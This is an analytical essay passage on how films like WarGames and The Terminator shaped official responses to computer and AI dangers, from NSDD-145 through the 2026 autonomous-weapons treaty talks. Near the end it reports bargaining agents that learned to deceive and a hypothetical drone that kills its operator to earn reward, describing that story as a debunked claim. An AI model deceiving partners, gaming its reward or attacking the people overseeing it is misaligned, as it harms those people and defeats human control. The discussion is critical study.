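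Vessey passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he reasoned that other countries could do the same to American ones. He was also a friend of Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could get into a computer network and look through its files. Lasker and his co-writer had also consulted Ware, who told them that NORAD's computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers left a port open so they could work from home on weekends.

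In effect, the film brought Ware's warning to the president. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls it the "WarGames Effect" when an expert helps make a frightening film so that people will take a danger seriously. A journalist who adds "Skynet" to a story about an AI agent is doing something different, because no expert designed *The Terminator* to show how such an agent might escape.

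Kaplan exaggerates when he writes that Ware's warnings "went unheeded for decades". President Carter issued a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977. A footnote in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) cites a 241-page overview of computer security that the Congressional Research Service completed in February 1983, four months before the film opened. Government specialists had been working on the subject for years before the film brought it to President Reagan's attention.

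### From the answer to an order

A CIA routing sheet dated September 7 is attached to a draft titled *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the sheet, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite Carter's directive. The group first met on August 29, less than three months after Reagan's question, and worked from a text the NSA had prepared. The CIA officer noted that adding computers to a policy on telecommunications "significantly changes the scope", and that the NSA's role was already controversial.

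The timing and the addition of computers fit Kaplan's account, but neither the draft nor the routing sheet mentions *WarGames* or Reagan's question. The staff may have wanted to update a six-year-old policy anyway, so the evidence that the film caused the revision comes from Kaplan's research rather than these papers.

Reagan signed the result, National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on September 17, 1984. The released text of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) does not mention the film either. It describes electronic systems as "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access, and related forms of technical exploitation", and warns that foreign nations were already exploiting them extensively. It created a steering group under the president's national security adviser and put the secretary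 of defense in charge of carrying out the policy. The NSA director became "national manager", with authority to look for weaknesses in government systems and set minimum standards for protecting them.

The directive, NSDD-145, dealt with only one of the film's two dangers. Its released text covers eavesdropping and break-ins but not machines that control weapons. In *WarGames*, the military has given a computer the power to launch missiles, and the computer cannot tell a game from a war. Lasker recalls that General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, liked this part of the story because the Defense Department kept pressing him to speed things up by taking people out of the loop. According to a film newsletter, *AMMC #2*, Congress and the press also took up the hacking and considered the AI plot too far-fetched. Reagan's government recognized a danger from people who misuse computers, so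 the case is weaker evidence that a film can make officials recognize a machine acting on its own, which is what an escape report describes.

### If the experts had said no

Like Reagan, every major American news organization asked officials whether the film's plot could happen, according to research by Stephanie Schulte cited in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, an essay on the film. *AMMC #2* quotes NBC's answer that nobody could play global thermonuclear war with NORAD, so viewers could "relax and enjoy the film."

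NBC and Latham could both have been right, because NBC was talking about starting a war from a bedroom and Latham about breaking into sensitive military computers. But if Vessey had given Reagan NBC's answer, Reagan would have had little reason to order a review, and the lawmakers who smiled would have felt vindicated. Reagan asked because of the film, but he needed experts to find out whether the danger was real. If they had wrongly said it was not, the film might even have done harm, because a president who has been reassured once is less likely to ask again.

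Reagan did not always wait for experts to agree. In March 1983 he had called on scientists to build lasers that could shoot down Soviet missiles, an idea that many dismissed as nutty. The administration went on to spend billions on the plan. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that science-fiction writers had directly inspired it. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's thinking about nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, and says only that the president thought about *WarGames* "a bit afterwards". This does not contradict Kaplan, whose claim is about computer security. But if Bankston is right, fiction could influence Reagan whether or not the technology was sound. *WarGames* led to a sensible policy because Latham knew from the NSA's operations that the danger was real.

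### The fight over NSDD-145

Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including those of businesses and private individuals. But the directive says only that private companies should be "encouraged, advised, and, where appropriate, assisted" in protecting important systems. An undated draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* refers to protecting "the Nation's" systems where the signed version has "the government's", which suggests that someone narrowed the policy before Reagan signed it.

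This did not satisfy Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and defender of civil liberties. The law barred the NSA from spying on Americans, and he did not want a presidential order to give it a role in their daily lives. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the directive a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). The Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* in October 1986. But Brooks won, and Congress passed a law that overrode the directive. President George H. W. Bush signed a revised version, *National Security Directive 42*, in July 1990.

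In Kaplan's account, the argument was about how much power the NSA should have. He does not report that Brooks or anyone else attacked the policy for having started with a Matthew Broderick film, though the joke would have been easy to make. If the discounting claim were right, we would expect such an attack.

### Biden and the Entity

Forty years later, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, also at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue, sentient AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported on the screening in *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press story published on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, had watched the film with him. In the story, which Fortune (2023) carried, Reed said that if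 Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

Reed's remark was modest, but others made it stronger as they repeated it. Two days later Fortune (2023) reported that the film had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. A newspaper column by Taylor Millard suggested that this might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise." Reed did not say that the film led to the order. He also did not describe a chain of events like the one that makes the *WarGames* case persuasive, in which the screening was followed by a question to a general, an answer and a review.

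Other factors also contributed to the order. Reed, who led the work on it, told reporters that AI had both impressed and alarmed Biden, who had seen fake images of himself and his dog and learned how convincingly software can clone a voice. Scientists had briefed him on what AI could do for physics and weather forecasting. Congress had only begun to debate safeguards, which left room for the president to act first. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, traces the policy to Reed's and Biden's belief that the big technology companies had become arrogant and that Washington had been too compliant with them.

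The contents of the order also suggest that the film played only a small part. The order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, which is at least relevant to a machine like the Entity. But *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024) also lists privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and competition among the order's aims, and these have little to do with the film's plot. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

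### A film clip beside a real break-in

*WarGames* prompted Reagan to ask whether something like its plot could happen, and *Mission: Impossible* at most made a question Biden was already asking more urgent. Neither president was evaluating a report of an actual incident, so neither case can show whether film imagery makes officials disbelieve a true report.

In the autumn of 1983, a House subcommittee under Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, held three days of hearings on computer security and watched a short clip from *WarGames*. The first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old from a Wisconsin group called the 414s, who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos National Laboratory and elsewhere. The hackers got into Los Alamos with a password from the manufacturer's manual, which nobody had changed when the system was installed. They then created an account named "Joshua", after the access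 code in the film. Patrick told the subcommittee that he first questioned the ethics of what he was doing when the FBI came to his door.

The subcommittee took the break-ins seriously despite their link to the film. The House Committee on Science and Technology published its report in April 1984. The subcommittee wanted a national commission, a federal center for reporting computer crime and better training for investigators. Bankston says lawmakers put the first federal anti-hacking provisions into a crime bill that same year, and that these led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. This is limited evidence against the discounting claim. The members had a confessed hacker in the room and the laboratory's own account of the intrusion, and they might have done the same without the clip. The intruders were also teenagers, so nobody had to believe anything strange about machines.

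The hearings also partly support the misdirection claim. The subcommittee found that the media consistently focused on hackers and other outsiders, although the greatest threat came from people with permission to use the computers. A film about a boy with a modem could only have encouraged that focus. But the subcommittee was not misled, since it recommended stricter clearance procedures for federal workers who handled sensitive data. It had heard from witnesses who knew the subject, including Willis Ware, who had advised the screenwriters on how their teenager could get into NORAD's computer. Ware testified on October 24 that the big threat to commercial systems came from insiders.

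## The campaign against killer robots, 2007 to 2026

Ronald Reagan got his worry from a film and asked experts whether it was real. The scientists who began warning about autonomous weapons in the late 2000s were worried about real military robotics, but people took their warnings for a film plot. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the definition depends on what a weapon does, not what it looks like. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a human operator makes every targeting decision.

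The campaign against killer robots offers evidence of how people used science-fiction films, although it is not a case of AI escaping control. A weapon that picks its own targets is doing what its owners built it to do, and no official had to decide whether to believe an escape report. The evidence comes from Charli Carpenter, one of the two political scientists who tested the words "killer robots" on the American public. She also interviewed leading campaigners for a treaty and observed their events for about two years. Scholars often assert that popular fiction influences world politics but rarely check by observation, as Carpenter noted when she published the study in 2016. Her evidence has weaknesses, because the campaigners were describing their own motives, partly in hindsight, and she had already defended them in public against the charge of scaremongering.

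### Why humanitarian groups first said no

As early as 2007, journalists mentioned *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series about a war with robots called Cylons, in stories about military robots. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, was concerned instead with the laws of war, which require soldiers to tell combatants from civilians. He told reporters in 2008 that he could see no way for an autonomous weapon to do this. In 2009 he and other scientists and philosophers formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They approached the humanitarian groups that campaign against particular weapons, but the groups turned them down.

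In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter wrote that the groups refused because they worried people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. Her 2016 study treats this as a disabling effect of fiction, lasting from about 2007 to 2010.

She uses the term "science-fictionalization" for this treatment of a real issue as fantasy. The idea draws on *Sovereignty and the UFO*, a 2008 article in which the political scientists Alexander Wendt and Raymond Duvall argued that governments and scholars dismiss unidentified flying objects without investigating them properly because asking about them had become taboo. Nobody has to show that a report is false if merely asking about it makes a person look foolish. The giggle factor, the laughter or embarrassment that keeps a strange-sounding issue off the agenda, can therefore deter people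 from raising the issue even before anyone has laughed.

The giggle factor seems to have affected the humanitarian groups in that way. In Carpenter's account, they expected other people to dismiss the subject, and they had reputations to protect. They did not say the scientists were wrong about robots and the laws of war. This is some of the best evidence for the discounting claim, because influential people turned down a serious issue and gave its likeness to fiction as a reason. But the evidence concerns charities, which choose their own causes, and their response to a forecast. A security official who receives a report of an actual break-in has less freedom to ignore it.

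The films were only part of the reason. The weapons did not exist yet, so groups used to working from the injuries that landmines and cluster bombs cause had no wounded people to interview. They might have hesitated even without the films, and by "it sounds like science fiction" they may have meant that there was nothing to document.

### One vocabulary for the public and another for diplomats

The subject then became respectable because campaigners could cite drones that armed forces already used and military research that governments were funding. In 2012 Article 36, an organization specializing in weapons and humanitarian law, became the first of the groups to call for a ban. It conceded that some people might dismiss autonomous military robots as science fiction, but answered that armies had already deployed systems that needed less and less human direction. It also compared the robots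 with existing munitions that go off when a sensor detects something nearby.

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, and in April 2013 it led the launch of a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The groups had once avoided the subject because of its association with films, but their campaign's name now encouraged that association. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament, told Carpenter that the campaigners had learned to use an insult as protection. He thought science fiction would be "the elephant in the room" if they never mentioned it, and that it was better to bring it up, drop it and move on to the real world.

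The campaign used the name "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it. With governments and military lawyers, it spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and the legal rules on telling civilians from combatants and avoiding excessive civilian harm. It called for a pre-emptive ban and stressed the need for "meaningful human control" over decisions to attack. It chose gears and crosshairs for its logo, and its mascot was a friendly robot named David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said its first press release had explained that it was "not talking about the Terminator", and she blamed the media for the silly headlines. Campaigners told Carpenter that they were "de-science-fictionalizing" the issue.

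The campaigners were not as strict about this as Carpenter suggests. Her study's bibliography includes two pieces from early 2014 by Wareham, the campaign's coordinator: *Robocop Hits the Right Messages*, on the campaign's website, and *Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots*, which Human Rights Watch put online six days before the first United Nations (UN) meeting on the weapons. So Wareham sometimes used film imagery to reach the public. The division between public and diplomatic language was clearer at the meeting itself. Wareham (2014), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW*, told the delegates that 51 organizations in 24 countries wanted a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" before anyone built them. In her opening words, she used "killer robots" only as part of the campaign's name.

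Campaigners and diplomats also joked about films in private, and Carpenter found that the jokes eased conversations that might have been hostile. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, an early blog post on the subject, Carpenter suggested that a silly metaphor can make an argument less tense and help people who disagree about very serious matters feel part of the same nerdy group. Laughter kept these conversations going, rather than preventing them as the giggle factor does, perhaps because the subject was already on the agenda and a diplomat who laughed at a Cylon joke still had to give his government's position afterwards.

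### Who brought the Terminator to Geneva

The meeting took place at the UN in Geneva from May 13 to 16, 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, and its members decide by consensus. Campaigners saw promise in the treaty because its members include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Human Rights Watch, 2014).

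Journalists used plenty of film imagery. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations" with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. According to Carpenter, no campaigner at the meeting cited either film in arguments on the floor. She writes that the speakers who referred to science fiction supported the weapons and wanted to make the campaign's case look like hype.

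Carpenter gives two examples. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the coalition of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, a legal expert at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and said that he would take an "objective" view and not demonize the weapons. Carpenter interprets this as a veiled jab at the campaigners. Only Melzer's slide is film imagery. He could also have been using it to ask his audience to put the film out of their minds, and promising objectivity doesn't make him a supporter of autonomous weapons. Carpenter describes a striking reversal, in which opponents of a ban used the Terminator to discredit its advocates, but her account depends on how she interpreted a few speakers.

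Arkin's case had little to do with films. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014) summarized it for the campaign. Arkin told the delegates that scientists had a responsibility to use technology to reduce "man's inhumanity to man". He considered humans the weakest point in the chain of decisions that ends in a killing, and thought robots could be faster and smarter. If engineers developed them properly, he argued, robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers can, and so save civilian lives. He thought a ban premature, but he said nobody should deploy such weapons unless they could comply with the laws of war, and he supported a moratorium until governments had agreed on what they were regulating. His paper for a meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross two months earlier, which appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), had "ethical restraint" in its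 title.

If Arkin is right about what robots could do, a ban would lead to deaths that robots could have prevented, and a campaign that wins support by frightening people would share the blame. Keith Wagstaff, who wrote about technology for NBC News, raised this concern when he asked whether hysteria over a "robopocalypse" could hold back technology that saves lives. Other skeptics doubted that a new treaty was necessary, because the existing laws of war already apply to any new weapon. They also complained, fairly, that the name "killer robots" takes a side before the discussion begins. The campaign chose the name for its power to attract attention and should have expected to be called emotional.

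Campaigners had substantive objections. Sharkey, who debated Arkin at the meeting, doubted that the technology could do what Arkin hoped. Wareham's group argued that a person should make the decision to kill even if a machine could make it well. Neither side's case depended on a film, and the charge of "hype" did not answer either of the campaigners' objections.

Some experts and officials also tried to correct the picture of a machine with a mind. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, warned delegates not to treat machines like people, because machines respond to inputs and do not make decisions. The American delegation agreed that "weapons systems don't make decisions" and said that machines only compare what they sense with criteria that people set.

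There is little sign that the headlines or the slide made delegates take the subject less seriously. The convention's staff counted 87 participating countries, a record for such a meeting, and Wareham noted that the delegates used every minute until the final afternoon. Five delegations (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) asked for a ban. Many more, including Britain, France and Germany, stressed human control. Wareham had an interest in describing the meeting as a success, but the attendance figure is not hers, and governments later held more meetings.

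### Generals, deputies and a spokesman

Military officials had no campaign to protect, so they could use the films more freely. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, did so on January 21, 2016, at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. He brought up the film himself, according to the Brookings transcript, *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016). The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, had asked whether the Navy should plan for more unmanned undersea vehicles. Selva replied that engineers could already build autonomous vehicles for land, sea and air, and that the hard question was whether people were willing to let them attack.

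Selva used the term "terminator conundrum" for the problem of a machine that can inflict mortal harm and has an intelligence of its own. Supposing that anyone could build a machine with a mind, he asked how its commanders would know what was in that mind and "know with certainty what it's going to do". O'Hanlon objected that some weapons already attack when they detect a particular sound or shape. Selva answered that those were robotic but not intelligent, because an engineer wrote the code and tested it until everyone knew what the weapon would do. He was prepared to let a weapon learn for itself what a target looks like and then find one, but a human would have to decide whether to attack.

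This supports the recognition claim, since Selva used the film to name the real problem that nobody can fully predict a system that has learned its behavior. The same problem arises when an AI agent leaves its sandbox. But his phrase "in the vehicle's mind" repeated the picture that the American delegation had tried to correct in Geneva twenty months earlier. The film helped Selva explain a position that his department already held. The Pentagon had issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, and American diplomats had cited it in Geneva.

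Selva's phrase "Terminator conundrum" also drew attention. The Joint Chiefs' own news service reported it, and Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016) illustrated it with the robot army from *Terminator 3*, although the article's first sentence was about Selva's call for an international debate. In an August speech covered by *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016), he said that humans would always be involved when American forces fought. He was pessimistic about other countries. In the Washington Examiner's *'Terminator conundrum'*, he favored looking at laws that might stop anyone from building such a system, but expected that "there will be violators."

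At a Senate committee hearing in July 2017, Senator Gary Peters asked Selva about a directive on autonomous weapons that was due to expire later that year. Selva wanted to keep the rule of human authority over killing because he feared releasing robots "that we don't know how to control". The IBTimes UK headline, *Sentient killer robots could go rogue, warns top US general*, added sentience, which was not in the warning the article quoted. A senator who saw only the headline might have asked whether a machine could become sentient, although Selva's concern was whether its operators could control it.

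Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense at the time of the Brookings talk, drew a different conclusion from the same film. He asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turn out to make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad. That question leads toward an arms race rather than the debate about limits that Selva's questions invite. Entman's definition of a frame includes both a problem and a remedy. Officials who accept the Terminator as the problem can still disagree about whether the remedy is to ban the machine or to build a better one.

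Reynolds (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, collected remarks like these from American defense officials and warned that talk of "them" having Terminators encourages people to think that faster technology brings safety. He argued that it also draws attention to future superintelligent machines and away from the less dramatic work for which the armed forces already use AI, such as sorting intelligence and suggesting targets. He cited Project Maven, which processes military data, and the company Palantir's claim that its software informs targeting decisions in Ukraine.

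Reynolds's argument is a version of the misdirection claim, but he shows only what officials said. The department whose leaders talked about Terminators also ran Project Maven, so the talk evidently did not distract the department itself. Legislators and voters are more likely to have missed the ordinary uses of AI. According to press investigations, Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems helped its army select people and buildings to attack in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns readers not to assume that these systems are autonomous weapons, since they support decisions that people make. A treaty on machines that attack by themselves might therefore leave them out. But the diplomats' choice of subject would produce that gap even if there were no films about robots.

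Lieutenant General John Shanahan, one of the officials Reynolds quotes, faced a similar discounting problem when he wanted the armed forces to adopt AI. He told Congress that AI seemed like science fiction to anyone who had not had the chance to use it. "We have to have people believe it's real and not just science fiction," he said. His complaint suggests that some officials discount claims about AI's powers as well as its dangers, and that he thought seeing a system work would persuade them. An escape report may be easier to believe than a promise or a forecast because it describes something a system has already done.

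The Chinese defense ministry has used *The Terminator* to criticize the United States. On March 11, 2026, a reporter asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare (The Express Tribune, 2026). Jiang said that giving algorithms power over life and death risked "technological runaway" and that "a dystopia depicted in the American film The Terminator could one day come true."

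The quotation is genuine. Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* gives Jiang's answer in Chinese and English. The Chinese version connects the film to control even more directly, mentioning technology getting out of control and the film's disaster in the same sentence. China Daily (2026) also reported his demand that all such weapons remain under human control. The ministry evidently did not fear looking foolish, but Jiang was using a rival's own film to criticize that rival, which carries little risk for a spokesman. His statement is not evidence that *The Terminator* has influenced how China judges its own weapons.

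### The treaty talks up to November 2026

Twelve years after the first meeting, the same convention still has no rules specifically for autonomous weapons. Governments came close to agreeing on the content of such rules in 2026. On September 4, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus. It sets out elements that could form the basis of an agreement, but leaves open whether that agreement would be legally binding.

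In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted for it and five against. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. A General Assembly resolution does not oblige states to sign a treaty, and even a majority this large cannot force a decision under the convention, where a single objection can block one.

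The convention's 128 members met in Geneva from November 16 for the review conference they hold every five years. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked them to start negotiating a binding protocol, with a one-year deadline. By then, campaigners no longer had to argue that the weapons were more than fiction. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty said the weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat", since reports of testing and deployment were growing. The statement still used "killer robots" once, as another name for autonomous weapons systems.

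The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. Government experts have two more years to work out an "instrument", which could be a treaty or something weaker, and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026 (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The Red Cross committee regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

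Objections from great powers were the main obstacle to a treaty on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on reports by The Guardian and the Associated Press. Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules. In these accounts, nobody called the weapons imaginary. Countries with advanced military technology are generally reluctant to accept limits on it, and this reluctance can be explained without reference to science-fiction films.

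### Whether the name helped

The best argument for the name is how quickly the issue reached the agenda once the campaign had started.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | Human Rights Watch publishes *Losing Humanity* |
| April 2013 | The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots begins |
| May 30, 2013 | Twenty countries discuss a UN expert's report on lethal robots at the Human Rights Council |
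| October 2013 | Sixteen countries tell a General Assembly committee that the weapons convention should take up the subject |
| November 15, 2013 | The convention's members agree by consensus to hold a meeting |
| May 2014 | Delegates from 87 countries attend it |

During 2013, 44 governments spoke publicly about the weapons for the first time. Any member of the convention could have blocked the November decision, but none did. Wareham called this a rare consensus on a new topic. A writer in The Atlantic thought choosing the name was the smartest thing the movement had done.

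But the campaign had other advantages besides its name. Human Rights Watch and its partners, unlike the scientists of 2009, knew how to run disarmament campaigns. The evidence about military robotics had improved. There was also a precedent for banning a weapon in advance, since the convention had prohibited blinding lasers in 1995. And France, whose ambassador was to chair the convention's November meeting, had proposed discussing the subject in a disarmament forum. A government also gives up very little by agreeing to four days of informal discussion, so consensus on holding a meeting is weak evidence of concern.

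The timing suggests that film imagery did not decide whether the issue was taken seriously. Reporters used the Terminator while humanitarian groups were refusing the issue, and they went on using it while governments were taking the issue up. Because the imagery was present throughout, it cannot by itself explain the change, though its effect may have depended on who was speaking. The comparison could discredit a few worried roboticists, whereas Human Rights Watch could put "killer robots" on the cover of a report and still get a meeting with an ambassador. The surveys also suggest that the name had little effect on opinion, since Young and Carpenter found that it made no significant difference to Americans' opposition to the weapons. It may have drawn editors' attention to the issue without changing anyone's mind.

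Serious negotiation went ahead despite the name, contrary to what the discounting claim in its strongest form would predict. But the name may have prolonged one misunderstanding, since A News was still explaining in November 2026 that the term "may conjure up a robot soldier". A minister new to the subject could make that mistake, though diplomats who had spent years on human control and the selection of targets were unlikely to.

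The name and the films could not give states that opposed binding rules a reason to accept them. Work's question about competitors shows why believing in the danger may not be enough, because an official can take autonomous weapons seriously and still conclude that his country needs them before its rivals have them. A treaty has to offer that official some assurance about the rivals. The members of the convention have until 2028 to propose a treaty.

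## Two stories that outran the facts, 2017 and 2023

"Killer robots" was a sensational name for weapons that armed forces were developing. But film imagery has also accompanied false reports of AI escaping control. In 2017 journalists wrote that Facebook had shut down two chatbots for inventing a secret language, and in 2023 that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The people involved corrected both stories within days. False reports like these could reasonably make officials skeptical of later reports, even if they have nothing against films.

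### How Facebook's chatbots became Skynet

The chatbots came from a research project on bargaining. *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) described pairs of programs that divided a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each program had its own private values for the items, adding up to ten points, and neither scored anything unless they reached a deal.

The researchers first trained the programs to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Then they had one program practice against another and rewarded it for the points it won. When both programs learned at the same time, their English deteriorated because they earned points only for good deals. The researchers therefore kept the second program fixed, explaining that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language." They also trained the first program on the human dialogues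 again after every four rounds of reward training. The paper does not mention a shutdown.

Facebook's blog post of June 14, 2017, was a little more exciting. It repeated the explanation almost word for word but added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating." Two days later, Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) reported that The Atlantic's Adrienne LaFrance had noticed this "buried line" and seen in it a glimpse of the future of language.

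On July 14 the design site Co.Design published a sample of the bots' conversation, in which one wrote that "balls have zero to me to me to me." Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained in the article that a bot might repeat a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. The fact-checking site Snopes found no dystopian scaremongering in the article. But Co.Design asked in the headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages, and wrote of the researchers in the summary, "Then they stopped it" (preserved in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*). That wording could easily lead a reader to mistake a change in the bots' training for an emergency.

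The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened human civilization, and he and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg were soon arguing about it in public. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced the Skynet comparison to a July 29 Inquisitr story and several other websites, which combined it with the chatbots' conversation from Co.Design. Indian news organizations then picked up the story from a wire agency, which wrongly placed the shutdown a few days after the quarrel and so made the chatbots seem to confirm Musk's warning.

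By the end of July, one site reported that "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language." The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency," according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017). The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language* (2017) also quoted the headline "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins," and described coverage claiming that the bots had invented the language to evade human supervision. That version presented the incident as an escape, although the bots had only bargained over imaginary hats.

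### Corrections that also mentioned Skynet

On July 31, two days after the Inquisitr story, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that researchers change the settings of an experiment all the time without "shutting down AI." The same day, McKay (2017) explained the experiment in Gizmodo, in *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*. The BBC's technology reporter also looked into the story, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down."

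The corrections disagreed about whether Facebook had shut anything down. The Register wrote that nobody had shut down any AI, while The Logical Indian wrote that Facebook had shut the project down because the bots were "too dumb." Lewis's account is the most reliable. He said the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots strayed from English and had used other techniques to get them to work as intended. The headlines had some basis in fact, but they were wrong about the panic, the motive and the end of the project.

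The reach of the corrections is hard to judge. The Independent's headline said that the robots were shut down, but its story included a note that the researchers had not panicked. People were still sharing the false version four years later, often with pictures of scary robots, when Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) debunked it again. Some readers evidently never learned that the alarm was false, so it could not have made them skeptical.

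The corrections also mentioned Skynet. McKay assured readers that Facebook had not feared it had "untethered a potential Skynet," and The Register wrote, "Skynet this ain't." Both were accurate, but they judged the experiment by how much it resembled the film, as the alarming stories had. The misdirection claim applies to such reassurance as well as to alarm.

The paper did contain a finding that deserved more attention. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design." An agent would pretend to want an item that was worth nothing to it, then give the item up later as if making a concession. This was only a bargaining trick in a simple game, but it worked on a partner. The Independent mentioned it further down its story, but none of the headlines that McKay and The Logical Indian collected did, perhaps because a secret language sounds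 more like a machine conspiracy than a bargaining trick does.

### The drone test that never took place

The 2023 story included film imagery from the start. The Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air and space combat in London on May 23 and 24, with more than 200 delegates from the armed services industry, universities and the media. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) reported on the talks for the Society, including one by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. The account of his talk had the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", which mjd.id.au's *AI’ll be back* (2023) reproduced.

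The programmer Simon Willison copied the key passage to his blog on June 1 (Willison, 2023). In it, Hamilton describes a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone was ordered to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. In his account, training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, so it attacked the human for preventing this by refusing permission.

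News organizations repeated this as fact. DP Tribune carried a version in which an Air Force official had said that a simulated drone "turned against and attacked its human user." This was close to the original, unlike the tabloid stories about Facebook, and the main error was already in the Society's account. Some people exaggerated it further. For example, the Daily Kos headline *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* left out the simulation and turned the operator into a commanding officer.

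By June 2 the Air Force had denied that any such simulation took place. Hamilton said he had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Willison updated his post and the Daily Kos page reproduced Hamilton's statement, so the correction reached at least some of the places where the claim had appeared.

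Hamilton withdrew the evidence but stood by the argument that a system that earns points only for destroying targets would score higher if it removed an operator who forbids strikes. But a thought experiment cannot show that a trained system would discover this strategy, or that its designers would forget to penalize it. Answering those questions requires real tests, such as the laboratory tests that AI companies published in 2025.

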